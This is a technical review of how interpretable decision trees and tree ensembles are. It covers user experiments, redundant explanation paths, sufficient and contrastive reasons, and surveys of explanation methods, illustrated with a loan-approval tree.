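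The trees' score of 77% is also less impressive than it looks, because guessing would get 50% of the answers right. If everyone who failed to follow the tree guessed, only about 54% of participants followed it to the right leaf. In the animal survey, the success rate on almost the same task was 97.6%. Several differences could explain the gap. Friedler and colleagues' participants mostly had no technical training, the features had names such as "a" and "b", and the trees could be much deeper. In one tree, one input reaches a leaf at depth 5 and another at depth 10. Participants were slower and less accurate when there were more steps, so depth probably explains part of the gap, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from those of the other differences.

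Experiments that screen their participants can understate how much difficulty lay people have. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people online to work with sets of if-then rules about the meals and medicines of imaginary aliens. They kept only the 367 who answered all the practice questions correctly in one of two rounds. For these participants, each extra line in a rule set added about a second to the response time, with no clear effect on accuracy. Each new concept that combined several conditions added about six seconds. Participants were also slower when the concept had a name and a separate definition than when its conditions were written into the rule itself, which Lage and colleagues had not expected. Participants again found it harder to judge whether a change to the input would alter the result than to work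 out the result itself. They took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer and made more mistakes.

Although these are rules rather than trees, they raise the same concern about the applicant who wants to know what to change. More than half of the recruits failed the practice questions, and the experiment cannot show how they would cope with an explanation from a bank.

A larger tree can also be more useful. Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, gave people trees of different depths that approximated a black-box model. Deeper trees led people to understand the model's behaviour better and trust it more. A deeper tree can approximate a black box more closely, so the benefit may come from the extra information. This is consistent with the evidence that long paths take more effort. Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Decision Trees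 for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, faced a similar trade-off when they used trees to train people to recognise cases of suspected cancer, because more rules can teach more but can also overload the learner. They built a model that predicts how well people will understand a tree and used it to choose trees for a second task, on Crohn's disease. People's understanding and classifications improved significantly, which suggests that testing trees on people is more useful than setting one size limit for every purpose.

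Experiments from 2026 do not change these findings much. *ReShap* (2026) had 50 participants infer the moves of a decision tree that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man. All four situations used the same model, so the study cannot show which tree size or format is best. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) tested four ways to write rules for loan and fraud decisions. Between 92% and 100% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. Preferences differed by profession. Finance and risk staff chose a rule that states the direction of each effect in 57% of their assessments, while AI researchers chose a points system in 72%. The tasks were closer to real loan decisions than tasks about animals or aliens are, but the participants were professionals and the experiment did not include trees. Neither study repeats the earlier experiments with larger trees and untrained people,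 and none of the scores for following a model show whether people would notice a wrong decision.

### Do people find shorter rules more convincing?

People may not find shorter rules more plausible, even if they are easier to follow. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this in a series of experiments with 390 online participants in the United States, Britain and Canada, who gave 2,958 judgments. In the main experiment, participants saw pairs of rules, one shorter and one longer, about traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, film ratings or poisonous mushrooms, and chose the rule in each pair that they found more plausible. The two rules applied to about the same number of examples, so neither had an obvious advantage as a prediction.

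Participants had no general preference for short rules. They tended to find longer rules more plausible for cities (a correlation of 0.20 between length and plausibility) and mushrooms (0.37), while the correlation was close to zero for traffic (0.05) and films (−0.01).

One possible reason people prefer longer rules is that they misread the word "and". In "He invited friends and colleagues", a guest need only be one of the two. Someone who reads a rule this way may think that each extra condition brings in more cases, when it excludes some. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment for cities and mushrooms with a quiz that checked whether participants understood "and" in its logical sense. The preference for longer rules vanished for cities (−0.03) but remained for mushrooms (0.28). The quiz also changed who took part, because 31% of candidates failed it for cities and 44% for mushrooms,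 compared with 11% and 13% before, so the result for cities may partly reflect a different group of people.

Another reason is that a longer rule can give a fuller picture. "It has a trunk" is enough to tell an elephant from other animals, but a description that adds the tusks, big ears and thick grey skin sounds more like an elephant. Psychologists have found that people often judge probability by this kind of resemblance. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, 85% of participants thought a woman with a history of political activism was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Experts can also prefer longer explanations, for better reasons. In a 1993 study by Kononenko, doctors rejected rules from a decision tree because they were too short, and preferred explanations that listed the evidence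 for and against a diagnosis.

This is awkward for tree-based explanations, because a learning program picks questions that separate the outcomes quickly and leaves out facts that would only make the explanation more complete. A lender could make a refusal sound more convincing by adding true facts about the applicant that played no part in the decision, but the explanation would be less faithful to how the decision was made.

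Similarly, people can overlook how few examples support a rule. In a further experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues told participants how many films each rule applied to and how often it was right. One rule was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%, and another for 29 of 55, or 53%. The one-point difference means very little with only 55 films. Across the film rules, participants tended to find a rule more plausible when its percentage was higher (a correlation of 0.24), but not when it applied to more films (−0.08). The leaves of a deep tree often rest on just a few examples, so a lender that shows applicants only the percentage may make a weak rule look well supported.

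## Is the path through a tree a good explanation of its decision?

The loan applicant who missed a payment, has a guarantor and earns 30,000 follows a path with three conditions. The low income alone guarantees the refusal, because the loan tree refuses everyone who earns less than 40,000, whatever their payment record. Having a guarantor can only help an applicant. The path accurately records the conditions the program checked, but if it is read as an explanation, it wrongly presents the missed payment and the guarantor as reasons for the refusal too.

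### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

Formal logic offers a way to separate the two kinds of condition. Write κ(x) for the decision that a model gives to input x, v for the applicant's own values and c for the applicant's decision, so that κ(v) = c. A set S of features is a sufficient reason for the decision if:

for every input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = c.

The reason is minimal if removing any feature from S breaks this guarantee. A program only has to try removing features one at a time, because fixing more values never undoes a guarantee. The refused applicant's only minimal sufficient reason is the low income.

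A sufficient reason answers the question "why this decision?". A contrastive explanation answers "why not a different one?". It is a minimal set Y of features that could change the decision if the others stayed the same:

there is an input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

For the refused applicant, the only contrastive explanation is again income. The two kinds of explanation differ for a second applicant, who earns 50,000, has not missed a payment and has a guarantor. This applicant's approval has two minimal sufficient reasons, "high income and no missed payment" and "high income and a guarantor". It also has two contrastive explanations. A low income would reverse the decision, and so would a missed payment together with the loss of the guarantor.

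Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, the contrastive change could reverse the decision while the supposedly sufficient values stayed fixed. The minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa, so a program that has all explanations of one kind can compute the other.

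### Why some paths are longer than they need to be

A tree's designer might hope to avoid unnecessary conditions by making the tree as small as possible. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, show that this does not always work. Their example is the function (x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄). Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a permanent job and savings (x₁ and x₂), or who owns a home and has insured it (x₃ and x₄). A tree for this rule has seven paths:

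| Path | Decision |
|---|---|
| no job, no home | refuse |
| no job, home, not insured | refuse |
| no job, home, insured | approve |
| job, savings | approve |
| job, no savings, no home | refuse |
| job, no savings, home, not insured | refuse |
| job, no savings, home, insured | approve |

Removing any question from this tree would change some decisions, but a path can still include conditions that its decision doesn't need. An applicant with a job, no savings and an insured home (1,0,1,1) gets the path in the last row. That path has four conditions, including the lack of savings, although having a home and insuring it are enough for approval. With more pairs of features, for a total of n features, there is an input whose path has n conditions although two are enough.

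*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022), a later paper by the same researchers, proves a stronger result for an even simpler rule, "x₁ or x₂ or … or xₘ". The rule could describe a lender that refuses anyone with at least one of m warning signs. A tree has to check the signs one at a time. If an applicant has only the last sign on the list, the path also includes the absence of all the others, so it has m conditions when that one sign is a sufficient reason for the refusal. Changing the order only changes which applicant gets the long path, so no learning program can avoid the problem for this rule.

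Trees without redundant paths exist, but they are rare. Every path in such a tree must be a minimal sufficient reason, and since each input follows only one path, no input can satisfy two of these reasons. The loan tree's lending rule has two minimal reasons for approval, and the second applicant, who has a high income, a clean record and a guarantor, satisfies both. A tree has to send this applicant down a single path, so it needs an extra condition to separate the two reasons. Every tree for this rule therefore has at least one redundant path, and in the original loan tree, three of the five paths are redundant.

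### How a program shortens a path

Removing the unnecessary conditions from a path is easy for a single tree. A path to a different decision is blocked if at least one of the applicant's fixed values contradicts it. A condition is unnecessary if every path to a different decision stays blocked without it.

For the applicant with a job, no savings and an insured home, the decision is an approval, so the program has to keep the four refusing paths blocked:

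| Refusing path | Values that block it |
|---|---|
| no job, no home | job, home |
| no job, home, not insured | job, insured |
| job, no savings, no home | home |
| job, no savings, home, not insured | insured |

The program works through the applicant's path from the bottom up:

1. It tries to drop "insured". This unblocks the last refusing path, so the condition stays.
2. It tries to drop "home". This unblocks the third path, so the condition stays.
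3. It tries to drop "no savings". This value blocks none of the refusing paths, so the condition goes.
4. It tries to drop "job". The first path is still blocked by "home" and the second by "insured", so the condition goes.

Only "owns a home and has insured it" remains. Each attempt takes at most one pass through the tree, so the total work grows no faster than the number of nodes times the number of features.

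The strict definition fixes each feature at the applicant's own value, so the refused applicant's sufficient reason is "income is exactly 30,000". Izza and colleagues instead use the tree's own conditions from the path. This gives "income is below 40,000", which shows the applicant the full range of incomes the reason covers.

The definition requires the guarantee to hold for every combination of values, including impossible ones such as an 18-year-old with 20 years of work experience, so an explanation can include conditions that no real case needs. Izza and colleagues also give a version of the procedure that accepts rules excluding impossible combinations, and it remains fast as long as the rules have a simple if-then form.

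### How common are redundant paths?

In their 2022 experiments, Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public data sets with two programs. The first, Interpretable AI, aims to produce trees that people can read, and they limited its trees to a depth of six. The second, ITI (Incremental Tree Induction), prunes its trees but had no depth limit. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees contained at least one unnecessary feature. The share varied widely, as these examples from the 2020 paper show:

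| Data set | Interpretable AI: paths | Redundant | ITI: paths | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 23 | 73% | 254 | 69% |
| German credit | 13 | 38% | 50 | 46% |
| Adult (census data) | 42 | 33% | 255 | 75% |
| Car | 22 | 86% | 29 | 65% |
| Pendigits (handwritten digits) | 61 | 0% | 469 | 25% |

Paths in the shallow trees often contain only a few unnecessary features, but paths in deep trees can contain many. On German credit, an average of 29% of the features in the Interpretable AI tree's redundant paths were unnecessary, or one or two conditions on a path of at most six. One ITI tree for thyroid data had a path of length 40 for which five or six features were enough, and a tree with 9,969 nodes for traffic accidents had a path of length 48 that could be reduced to nine.

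Shortening the paths took an average of 0.06 seconds for each Interpretable AI tree on a laptop, compared with 70 seconds to train the tree. For the ITI trees, the average was 0.29 seconds and the maximum was 5.4 seconds.

Izza and colleagues also checked 24 trees from textbooks and other publications, and every one had at least one redundant path. One of these trees is the first figure in the book that introduced CART, and two of its four paths are redundant.

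Even learning programs that search for the best possible small tree produce paths with unnecessary conditions. They penalize each leaf, which keeps the tree small but does not prevent this. In four published trees from two such programs, OSDT and GOSDT, between 55% and 75% of the paths had at least one unnecessary condition. One path in a tree for tic-tac-toe positions had five conditions, of which two were enough to determine the prediction. Another published tree predicts whether someone will reoffend. One of its paths predicts reoffending for people aged 25 or under with two or three prior offences and no juvenile crimes, but the condition about juvenile crimes is unnecessary because age and prior offences already determine the prediction.

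Izza and colleagues report that redundant paths cover 20.1% of the possible inputs for the Interpretable AI trees and 37.7% for the ITI trees, with a maximum of 98%. They conclude that some trees cannot give a short explanation for the vast majority of cases. These percentages count possible inputs, so they don't measure how many people would receive a redundant explanation. If income is recorded only as above or below 40,000, for example, the loan tree has eight possible inputs. Its redundant paths cover four of them, but only 15 of the lender's 100 past applicants followed those paths.

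### Different trees that make the same decisions

The order of a tree's tests also affects which conditions appear on a path. The smaller loan tree, which makes the same decisions as the original, tests income first, then missed payments, and then, if a payment was missed, whether there is a guarantor. The refused applicant's path through it has only one condition, low income.

However, the smaller tree gives redundant paths to more applicants, 35 of the 100 compared with 15 for the original tree. Thirty of the lender's past applicants had a high income, a missed payment and no guarantor. Their path in the original tree is "missed a payment, no guarantor", which is minimal. In the smaller tree it is "high income, missed a payment, no guarantor", which lists a high income among the reasons for refusing a loan.

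In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) call two trees predictively equivalent if they make the same prediction for every input. They point out that a learning program usually picks one of the equivalent trees arbitrarily. To find out how common such trees are, they listed all the small trees that score nearly as well as the best one for each of four data sets. For COMPAS, a set of records about rearrests, there were 12,785 trees on average but only 2,135 different sets of predictions. For a data set on shopping coupons, there were 666 trees and 55 sets of predictions. Some of the variety that Breiman called the Rashomon effect therefore comes from different arrangements of the same predictions, although thousands of trees that make different predictions may remain.

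McTavish and colleagues replace the tree with a list of conditions that does not depend on the order of the questions. They join all paths to the same decision with "or" and simplify the result with the Quine–McCluskey method, a procedure from the 1950s for finding the shortest formula of this kind. Both loan trees then become:

- **Approve** if income is at least 40,000 and there is no missed payment, or if income is at least 40,000 and there is a guarantor.
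- **Refuse** if income is below 40,000, or if there is a missed payment and no guarantor.

Each item in the list is a minimal sufficient reason. The list also helps when information is missing. If an application shows an income of 30,000 but has no payment record, the original tree can't be followed past its first question, but the list still gives a refusal.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, find two problems with this method. The first is that it can be slow, because Quine–McCluskey starts by listing all the minimal sufficient reasons, and their number can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. On a 39-node tree they built to trigger this growth, the standard software took 2,789 seconds. With 45 nodes, it had not finished after 150,000 seconds (almost 42 hours).

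The second problem is that the software can wrongly report that two equivalent trees are different. A rule can have several shortest formulas, and the software may choose one for the first tree and another for the second. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give an example of a rule with four features and two shortest formulas. McTavish and colleagues rule out this error by requiring the software to sort its input and always make the same choices, and their proof is correct under those conditions. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev object that most programming languages do not guarantee such behaviour.

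They also show that comparing two trees doesn't require the shortest formula. For each path in the first tree, a program can look for a path in the second that leads to a different decision, where some input could follow both paths. If it finds such a pair, the trees differ, and otherwise they are equivalent. This takes polynomial time. Comparing two trees with 1,203 nodes took 3.7 seconds, and comparing two with 6,003 nodes took 469 seconds. Either method works for a tree as small as the loan tree, and the list of conditions is still useful for people to read.

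Equivalent trees have the same sufficient reasons, because the definition depends only on the decisions and not on the order of the questions. This is a strong argument for using sufficient reasons as explanations. But a program that only shortens the path, as the procedure of Izza and colleagues does, loses part of this advantage. The second applicant, with a high income, a clean record and a guarantor, gets the reason "high income and no missed payment" from either loan tree, because neither path includes a question about a guarantor. A third equivalent tree, with a question about income followed by one about a guarantor, would give "high income and a guarantor" instead. To find both reasons, the program has to start with all of the applicant's values.

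### Forests and boosted trees

Since checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete for an ensemble, researchers use general-purpose solvers. A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. To test a set of values from a refused applicant, a program writes a formula that describes the trees and their vote, fixes those values and requires an approval. If the solver finds a solution, that solution describes an applicant who shares the values but gets the loan, so the set is not sufficient. If it proves that no solution exists, the set is sufficient. The program can then try dropping values one at a time, as with a single tree, but each attempt requires another search.

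MaxSAT solvers handle a related problem, where some constraints must hold and as many of the others as possible should be satisfied. For a single tree, Izza and colleagues use MaxSAT to find a shortest sufficient reason by leaving as many features free as possible. MaxSAT also suits boosted trees, since a solver can search for the input that keeps the fixed values and moves the total score furthest towards the opposite decision.

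A third option is answer set programming, in which a programmer writes rules and constraints and a solver lists the solutions. Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026) compared it with PyXAI, a SAT-based program, in *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*. They used 20 data sets, with 100 test cases from each and a limit of 100 seconds per case. The ensembles had 100 trees with a depth of up to six. The table shows how often each method found at least one explanation within the time limit.

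| Explanation | Model | SAT | Answer set programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | single tree | 100% | 100% |
| Sufficient | random forest | 100% | 57.7% |
| Majority | random forest | 100% | 98.7% |
| Contrastive | random forest | 60.8% | 100% |
| Tree-specific | boosted trees | 100% | 20.8% |

The SAT program found a sufficient reason for every forest decision, so the worst-case complexity was not a barrier at this size. Finding all the explanations for a decision was much harder. For majority explanations of forests, the SAT program found them all in 0.4% of cases and answer set programming did so in 6.4%.

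Majority explanations make the search easier by fixing enough values to settle the votes of more than half of the trees individually. The explanation always guarantees the decision, but it may include values that aren't needed. Suppose a forest has three trees. The first approves applicants with a high income, the second approves those with a guarantor, and the third approves those without one. The second and third trees always vote opposite ways, so a high income is enough for approval. But a majority explanation has to settle two trees individually, so it also includes whether the applicant has a guarantor.

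Tree-specific explanations make a similar compromise for boosted trees. To explain an approval, the program fixes the chosen values and adds up the lowest score each tree could then give. If the total is enough for approval, those values guarantee the decision. But different trees may reach their lowest scores on different inputs, so the true minimum can be higher than this total and the explanation longer than necessary.

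Even a guaranteed explanation may be useless to an end user. In the German credit cases where answer set programming found all the majority explanations, the explanations averaged 82.6 conditions. Several conditions can concern the same feature, such as two different income thresholds, but the list would still be far too long for an applicant. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (Takemura and Inoue, 2024) presents an earlier method that uses answer set programming to select a short set of rules from an ensemble. Those rules imitate the model but are not guaranteed to match it in every case.

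### The steps taken and the facts that mattered

Supporters of paths can reply that a path shows what the program actually did. The program checked the payment record first, then the guarantor, then the income, and a sufficient reason omits the order of these checks. This reply is convincing for some purposes. A developer needs the path to find out why the program asked for a document, and an auditor needs it to confirm that the program followed the approved procedure.

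The path is a less convincing explanation for the applicant. McTavish and colleagues note that a tree represents both a set of decisions and one way of working them out. The applicant wants to know about the decision, but the order of the questions probably just reflects how the tree was trained. An applicant who reads that having a guarantor was a reason for the refusal may wrongly decide to apply without one next time.

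The shorter explanation can also mislead. If the lender mentions only the low income, the applicant may raise it to 40,000 and drop the guarantor, and the missed payment will then lead to another refusal. Having a guarantor did not contribute to the first refusal, but the applicant would need one to be approved. A contrastive explanation is less likely to mislead if it includes the condition that everything else must stay the same.

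Izza and colleagues go further and argue that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. Their results support this claim, but they did not test whether people understand shortened paths better. The experiments on comprehensibility suggest that shorter paths are easier to follow, but Fürnkranz and colleagues found in their experiments that people do not always consider shorter rules more convincing.

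### When one decision has many sufficient reasons

One problem with sufficient reasons is that a single decision can have a great many of them. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev construct a tree with seven features and 21 nodes in which one decision has eight minimal sufficient reasons. Each contains the seventh feature and one feature from each of three pairs. Every extra pair adds only six nodes but doubles the number of reasons, so a tree with 41 features and 123 nodes can have more than a million for a single decision. Ordinary data produce fewer reasons, but there can still be too many to show anyone. In the 2022 experiments, one path of length 10 in a tree for insurance data had 39 minimal reasons, with two to four features each.

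A program could report the shortest reason, but that is hard to find even for a single tree and may not be the most useful. It could also report which features appear in every reason and which appear in none. Contrastive explanations are easier to list in full, because a single tree has at most one for each path that leads to a different decision. The constructed tree with more than a million sufficient reasons has only 21 contrastive explanations for the same decision.

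The choice matters even in the loan tree. An applicant who has missed a payment, has no guarantor and earns less than 40,000 has two minimal sufficient reasons, the path "missed a payment, no guarantor" and the low income. If told only the path, the applicant may find a guarantor, reapply and be turned down because of income. If told only about the income, they may find a better-paid job and be turned down for lack of a guarantor. The contrastive explanations avoid both mistakes because each combines a higher income with either a guarantor or a clean payment record.

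## Which explanation methods do the surveys cover, and how do they sort them?

A lender that replaces its tree with a forest can choose from many other kinds of explanation besides sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for tree ensembles, most of which approximate the model without guarantees. Several surveys list and sort these methods. The early surveys cover black-box models of every kind, and the later ones cover only forests or boosted trees.

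### Surveys of black-box models in general

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, sort methods by the problem they solve. For a lender with a forest, their four problems would be:

- Model explanation: find a readable model that imitates the forest for all applicants.
- Outcome explanation: account for one decision, such as the refusal of one applicant.
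- Inspection: show some aspect of the forest's behaviour, for example with a plot of how its answers change with income.
- Transparent design: do without the forest and train a readable model on the lender's records.

They count single trees, rules and linear models among the few models that researchers recognise as interpretable, and tree ensembles as black boxes. Their overview contains nine methods for tree ensembles and puts all nine under model explanation. Under this classification, the lender would have needed a model-agnostic method such as LIME to explain a single refusal. LIME fits a simple model to the forest's predictions near one input. But the classification overstates the lack of tree-ensemble methods for explaining single decisions, because one of the nine, published by Tolomei and colleagues in 2017, finds changes that would move a particular case into another class. A refused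 applicant might ask for that kind of explanation.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues covered about 400 works in their 2019 survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*. They sort methods by the type of model and then by technique. In their overview, decision trees do not need post hoc analysis but tree ensembles do, because combining trees removes every kind of transparency. Most of the techniques they found for ensembles either simplify the model or measure the relevance of its features, and few deal with boosting.

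Burkart and Huber sort methods by whether the explanation arises while the model is being designed or after it is trained. According to Miteloudis and Hatzilygeroudis, Burkart and Huber treat trees as the standard example of built-in transparency and ensembles as black boxes that need a simpler surrogate model. The general surveys therefore classify ensembles the same way, but they give little guidance on how to choose among the methods for explaining them.

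### What the surveys of tree ensembles counted

Haddouchi and Berrado (2024), in *A survey and taxonomy of methods interpreting random forest models*, searched for papers from 2001 to 2021 that combined "random forest" with a form of "interpret" or "explain". They found 974 records, or 751 without duplicates, and examined 73 papers in full. They kept the 43 that proposed an original method for general use, and dropped ten others because they only applied existing methods. Following up citations added 16 papers that the keyword search had missed, more than a quarter of the final 59.

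About 97% of the methods in these papers are post hoc. Of those, 87% use the internal structure of the forest and 13% are model-agnostic. Haddouchi and Berrado acknowledge that the 13% is probably too low, because a paper about a method for any kind of model may not mention random forests.

Gonçalves and de Carvalho (2025), in *A Review of Interpretability Methods for Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, cover 70 studies available by May 2024. Of these, 23 are surveys, 8 propose new methods and 39 apply existing methods to boosted trees. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features, appears in 32 of the 39 applications. Four of the 39 concern finance, and three of those used SHAP while the other used LIME. The review reports that only one study, on sales forecasts, used contrastive explanations, and that all the others looked at the importance of features for the model as a whole.

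These numbers come from a narrow search that required a paper to contain an exact phrase such as "explainability method" and another such as "gradient boosted trees". A study that referred to its model only as XGBoost would not match, although Gonçalves and de Carvalho also followed up the references in the surveys they found.

Miteloudis and Hatzilygeroudis cover forests and boosted trees together. They selected 62 works, mostly from 2020 to 2025. They give their search terms but not the number of records they found or rejected, so a reader cannot tell how selective they were.

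None of the search terms in the three surveys refers to experiments with people, so the searches could easily miss those by Piltaver and colleagues and by Friedler and colleagues. The surveys are therefore better evidence of which methods exist than of how much researchers know about the people who use them.

### Families of methods and the questions they answer

Haddouchi and Berrado divide the methods for random forests into five families. Nearly 40% extract rules from the forest, and about 30% describe the effect of its features. Another 14% are templates or web interfaces, which mostly make existing methods easier to use, and 7% rely on similarities between cases. The rest either reduce the number of trees or combine several approaches. Rule extraction is the most versatile family, since around 60% of its methods can give an overview of the model, explain single predictions and reveal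 patterns in the data.

Gonçalves and de Carvalho sort 17 explanation methods for boosted trees into four categories. Nine measure feature importance, six simplify the model, one gives contrastive explanations and one gives prototypes, which are typical cases from the data.

Miteloudis and Hatzilygeroudis sort methods by scope and by technique. They distinguish explanations of the whole model from explanations of single cases, and methods that explain a finished ensemble from ensembles that are readable by design. Methods for explaining a finished ensemble include rules, simpler stand-in models, counterfactuals, and methods that smooth the trees' outputs or explain different regions of the data separately. Ensembles that are readable by design include sums of a few small trees and systems that send each case to one of several simple trees.

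Sorting methods by the questions they answer is more helpful to users. Haddouchi and Berrado recommend a 2020 question bank by Liao and colleagues, which lists questions people ask about AI systems and matches them with methods. The table does something similar for tree ensembles, mostly with questions a loan applicant might ask.

| Family | What the user receives | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
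| Rule extraction | a list of if-then rules | What rules does the model roughly follow? |
| Surrogate model | a simple model that imitates the ensemble | How does the model decide in general, or in cases like mine? |
| Feature attribution | a number for each feature | How much did my income count? |
| Dependence plot | a curve for one or two features | How do the chances of approval change as income rises? |
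| Prototypes and similar cases | typical or comparable past cases | Which earlier applicants does the model treat like me? |
| Counterfactual | a small change that reverses the decision | What would have got me the loan? |
| Size reduction | an ensemble with fewer trees | Which trees are enough to make good decisions? |
| Interactive display | charts to explore | Does the model show patterns or faults worth checking? |
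| Transparent design | a readable model instead of the usual ensemble | Can I follow the model itself? |

For a refused applicant, the most urgent question is probably how to get the loan. Counterfactual methods answer it, and Miteloudis and Hatzilygeroudis cite nine of them for tree ensembles. Yet only one of the 39 applications that Gonçalves and de Carvalho reviewed used a method of this kind. Many of those applications are in engineering or ecology, where there is no applicant to advise, but the four finance studies did not use counterfactuals either.

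The surveys also give little attention to sufficient reasons, which are facts about a case that guarantee the model's decision. Haddouchi and Berrado include a method by Izza and Marques-Silva that uses a SAT solver to find them for random forests, but none of the methods that Gonçalves and de Carvalho list finds them for boosted trees. A lender relying on the latter review would not learn that it can ask which facts about an applicant guarantee a refusal.

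The boundaries between the families are partly arbitrary. Guidotti and colleagues put LIME under feature importance because its output is a list of weights. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, like Gonçalves and de Carvalho, put it under simplification because it builds a simpler model. Haddouchi and Berrado discuss it with similarity between cases because it gives more weight to inputs that resemble the one it explains.

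The classification of Tree Space Prototypes varies even more. This method treats two cases as similar if they often end up in the same leaves, and uses that measure to pick typical examples. The four surveys that include it each put it in a different category: decision trees, similarity, prototypes and visualisation. The share of methods in each family therefore depends partly on who did the sorting, so small differences between the shares mean little.

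### Disagreements about terms and single trees

The surveys also use the same words for different things. Haddouchi and Berrado apply the term "ante hoc", the opposite of post hoc, to information that a random forest produces as a by-product of training, such as an importance score for each feature. Miteloudis and Hatzilygeroudis use it for models that people can read directly, and they give importance scores from a dense forest as an example of explaining an opaque model.

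Haddouchi and Berrado were looking for ways to explain ordinary random forests, and they excluded papers that modified the forest. Their 97% figure therefore cannot show whether researchers have put much work into building readable ensembles.

The surveys also disagree about single trees. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list post hoc analysis as "not needed" for trees, but they also say that a tree becomes less transparent as it grows. They acknowledge that logistic regression, which they also class as transparent, may need post hoc explanations when the audience is not expert. By contrast, Gonçalves and de Carvalho cite a 2022 survey by Rawal and colleagues that counts decision trees as non-transparent, like ensembles.

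The evidence best fits Burkart and Huber's middle position, that someone still has to extract an explanation from a readable tree. Anyone can follow the loan tree, so it makes little sense to group it with a forest of 500 trees. But post hoc analysis, such as Izza and colleagues' procedure for shortening paths, can be useful even for a tree that fits on one page.

### Which methods do the surveys recommend, and why?

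For boosted trees, Gonçalves and de Carvalho recommend decision rules to explain specific decisions and SHAP to rank the features. They also suggest three less common methods. RULECOSI+ combines and simplifies rules to give an overview of the model, inTrees extracts and prunes rules for a closer analysis of its structure, and Tree Space Prototypes provides representative cases. For forests, Haddouchi and Berrado see rule extraction as the key to natural understanding. Miteloudis and Hatzilygeroudis consider approximate explanations too risky for regulated fields such as finance and law, where they recommend exact rule extraction or sets of counterfactuals with a guarantee. For health research, they suggest a version of SHAP or causal rules.

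Gonçalves and de Carvalho argue that SHAP fits boosting because a decision tree can represent a game in which players move one after another, and each boosted tree improves on the one before. The analogy is weak, because SHAP comes from cooperative game theory and averages over all combinations of features, regardless of the order in which the trees split on them. Miteloudis and Hatzilygeroudis give a better technical reason, which is that the TreeSHAP variant uses the trees' structure to calculate SHAP values efficiently. Neither reason is evidence that a loan applicant would understand the result.

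SHAP's popularity is not good evidence for it either. None of the studies that Gonçalves and de Carvalho reviewed said they chose it because it suits boosted trees. Some researchers seem to use whatever their software offers. One study of football injuries used a library's default importance measure, which counts how often the trees split on a feature, without describing the method. The choice matters, because SHAP and three other measures gave substantially different results on the same model in a 2019 study by Stojić and colleagues. None of the 39 applications used RULECOSI+, inTrees or Tree Space Prototypes, so the review offers no practical experience to support recommending them.

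Miteloudis and Hatzilygeroudis argue for exact rule extraction in finance on the grounds that it gives absolute logical certainty. They cite two methods, one based on integer programming and the other on Takemura and Inoue's work with answer set programming. Both look for the best set of rules by some measure, but the best short set, including Takemura and Inoue's, can still disagree with the ensemble, so it is not necessarily a faithful explanation. A lender that needs certainty about a particular refusal should ask for a sufficient reason, or for a counterfactual that it has checked against the model.

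Haddouchi and Berrado prefer rules because they think the "if-then" form suits human thinking, provided the rules are short and few. That is plausible, but Huysmans and colleagues found that business students did better with decision tables than with rules. Haddouchi and Berrado also note that extracted rules often leave many cases unexplained, can overlap, and may seem counter-intuitive to experts because the program selects them without considering what the features mean.

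### How many methods have researchers tested on users?

In 2018, Guidotti and colleagues found that none of the works they reviewed had measured how long people take to understand an explanation. Some used model size as a substitute, such as the depth of a tree or the number of conditions in a rule.

Haddouchi and Berrado found tests with users in only eight of the 59 papers they reviewed. They conclude that research on explaining random forests is far from the scientific rigour it needs. Their count covers only the papers that introduced the methods, so other researchers may have tested some of the methods later.

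| Studies | Participants | What the researchers wanted to show |
|---|---|---|
| Four studies | 10, 13, 15 and 46 people with a background in machine learning | The explanations help technical users understand and check a forest's predictions |
| Three studies | 33, 34 and 42 online workers without that background | The explanations agree with human intuition better than those of other methods |
| The LIME study | 100 online workers without that background and 27 graduate students with it | The explanations help people choose between models, improve a model and see when it will fail |

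Even these eight studies reveal little about end users. Half of them tested only people with technical knowledge. The LIME study had the most participants, but it did not test a random forest. The remaining three studies, with a total of 109 untrained participants, compared explanations with human intuition. Agreement with intuition is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful to the model. No study in the table aimed to find out whether a person affected by a decision can work out what to do next.

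Haddouchi and Berrado recommend that developers test explanations on their intended users before deploying a forest. They cite experiments by Lahav and colleagues and by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which explanations worked less well for people than their designers had expected.

The other two surveys of tree ensembles give users less weight. Gonçalves and de Carvalho call for more evaluation, and mention the available tools and resource demands such as processing time, but not whether people understand the results. Miteloudis and Hatzilygeroudis rate six groups of methods on usability, computational cost, scalability and stability. For usability, five groups get "high" and counterfactuals get "very high", so the scores are little help in choosing a method. They describe their ratings as a qualitative judgement based on complexity theory and the works they reviewed, and they cite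 no user tests for the usability scores.

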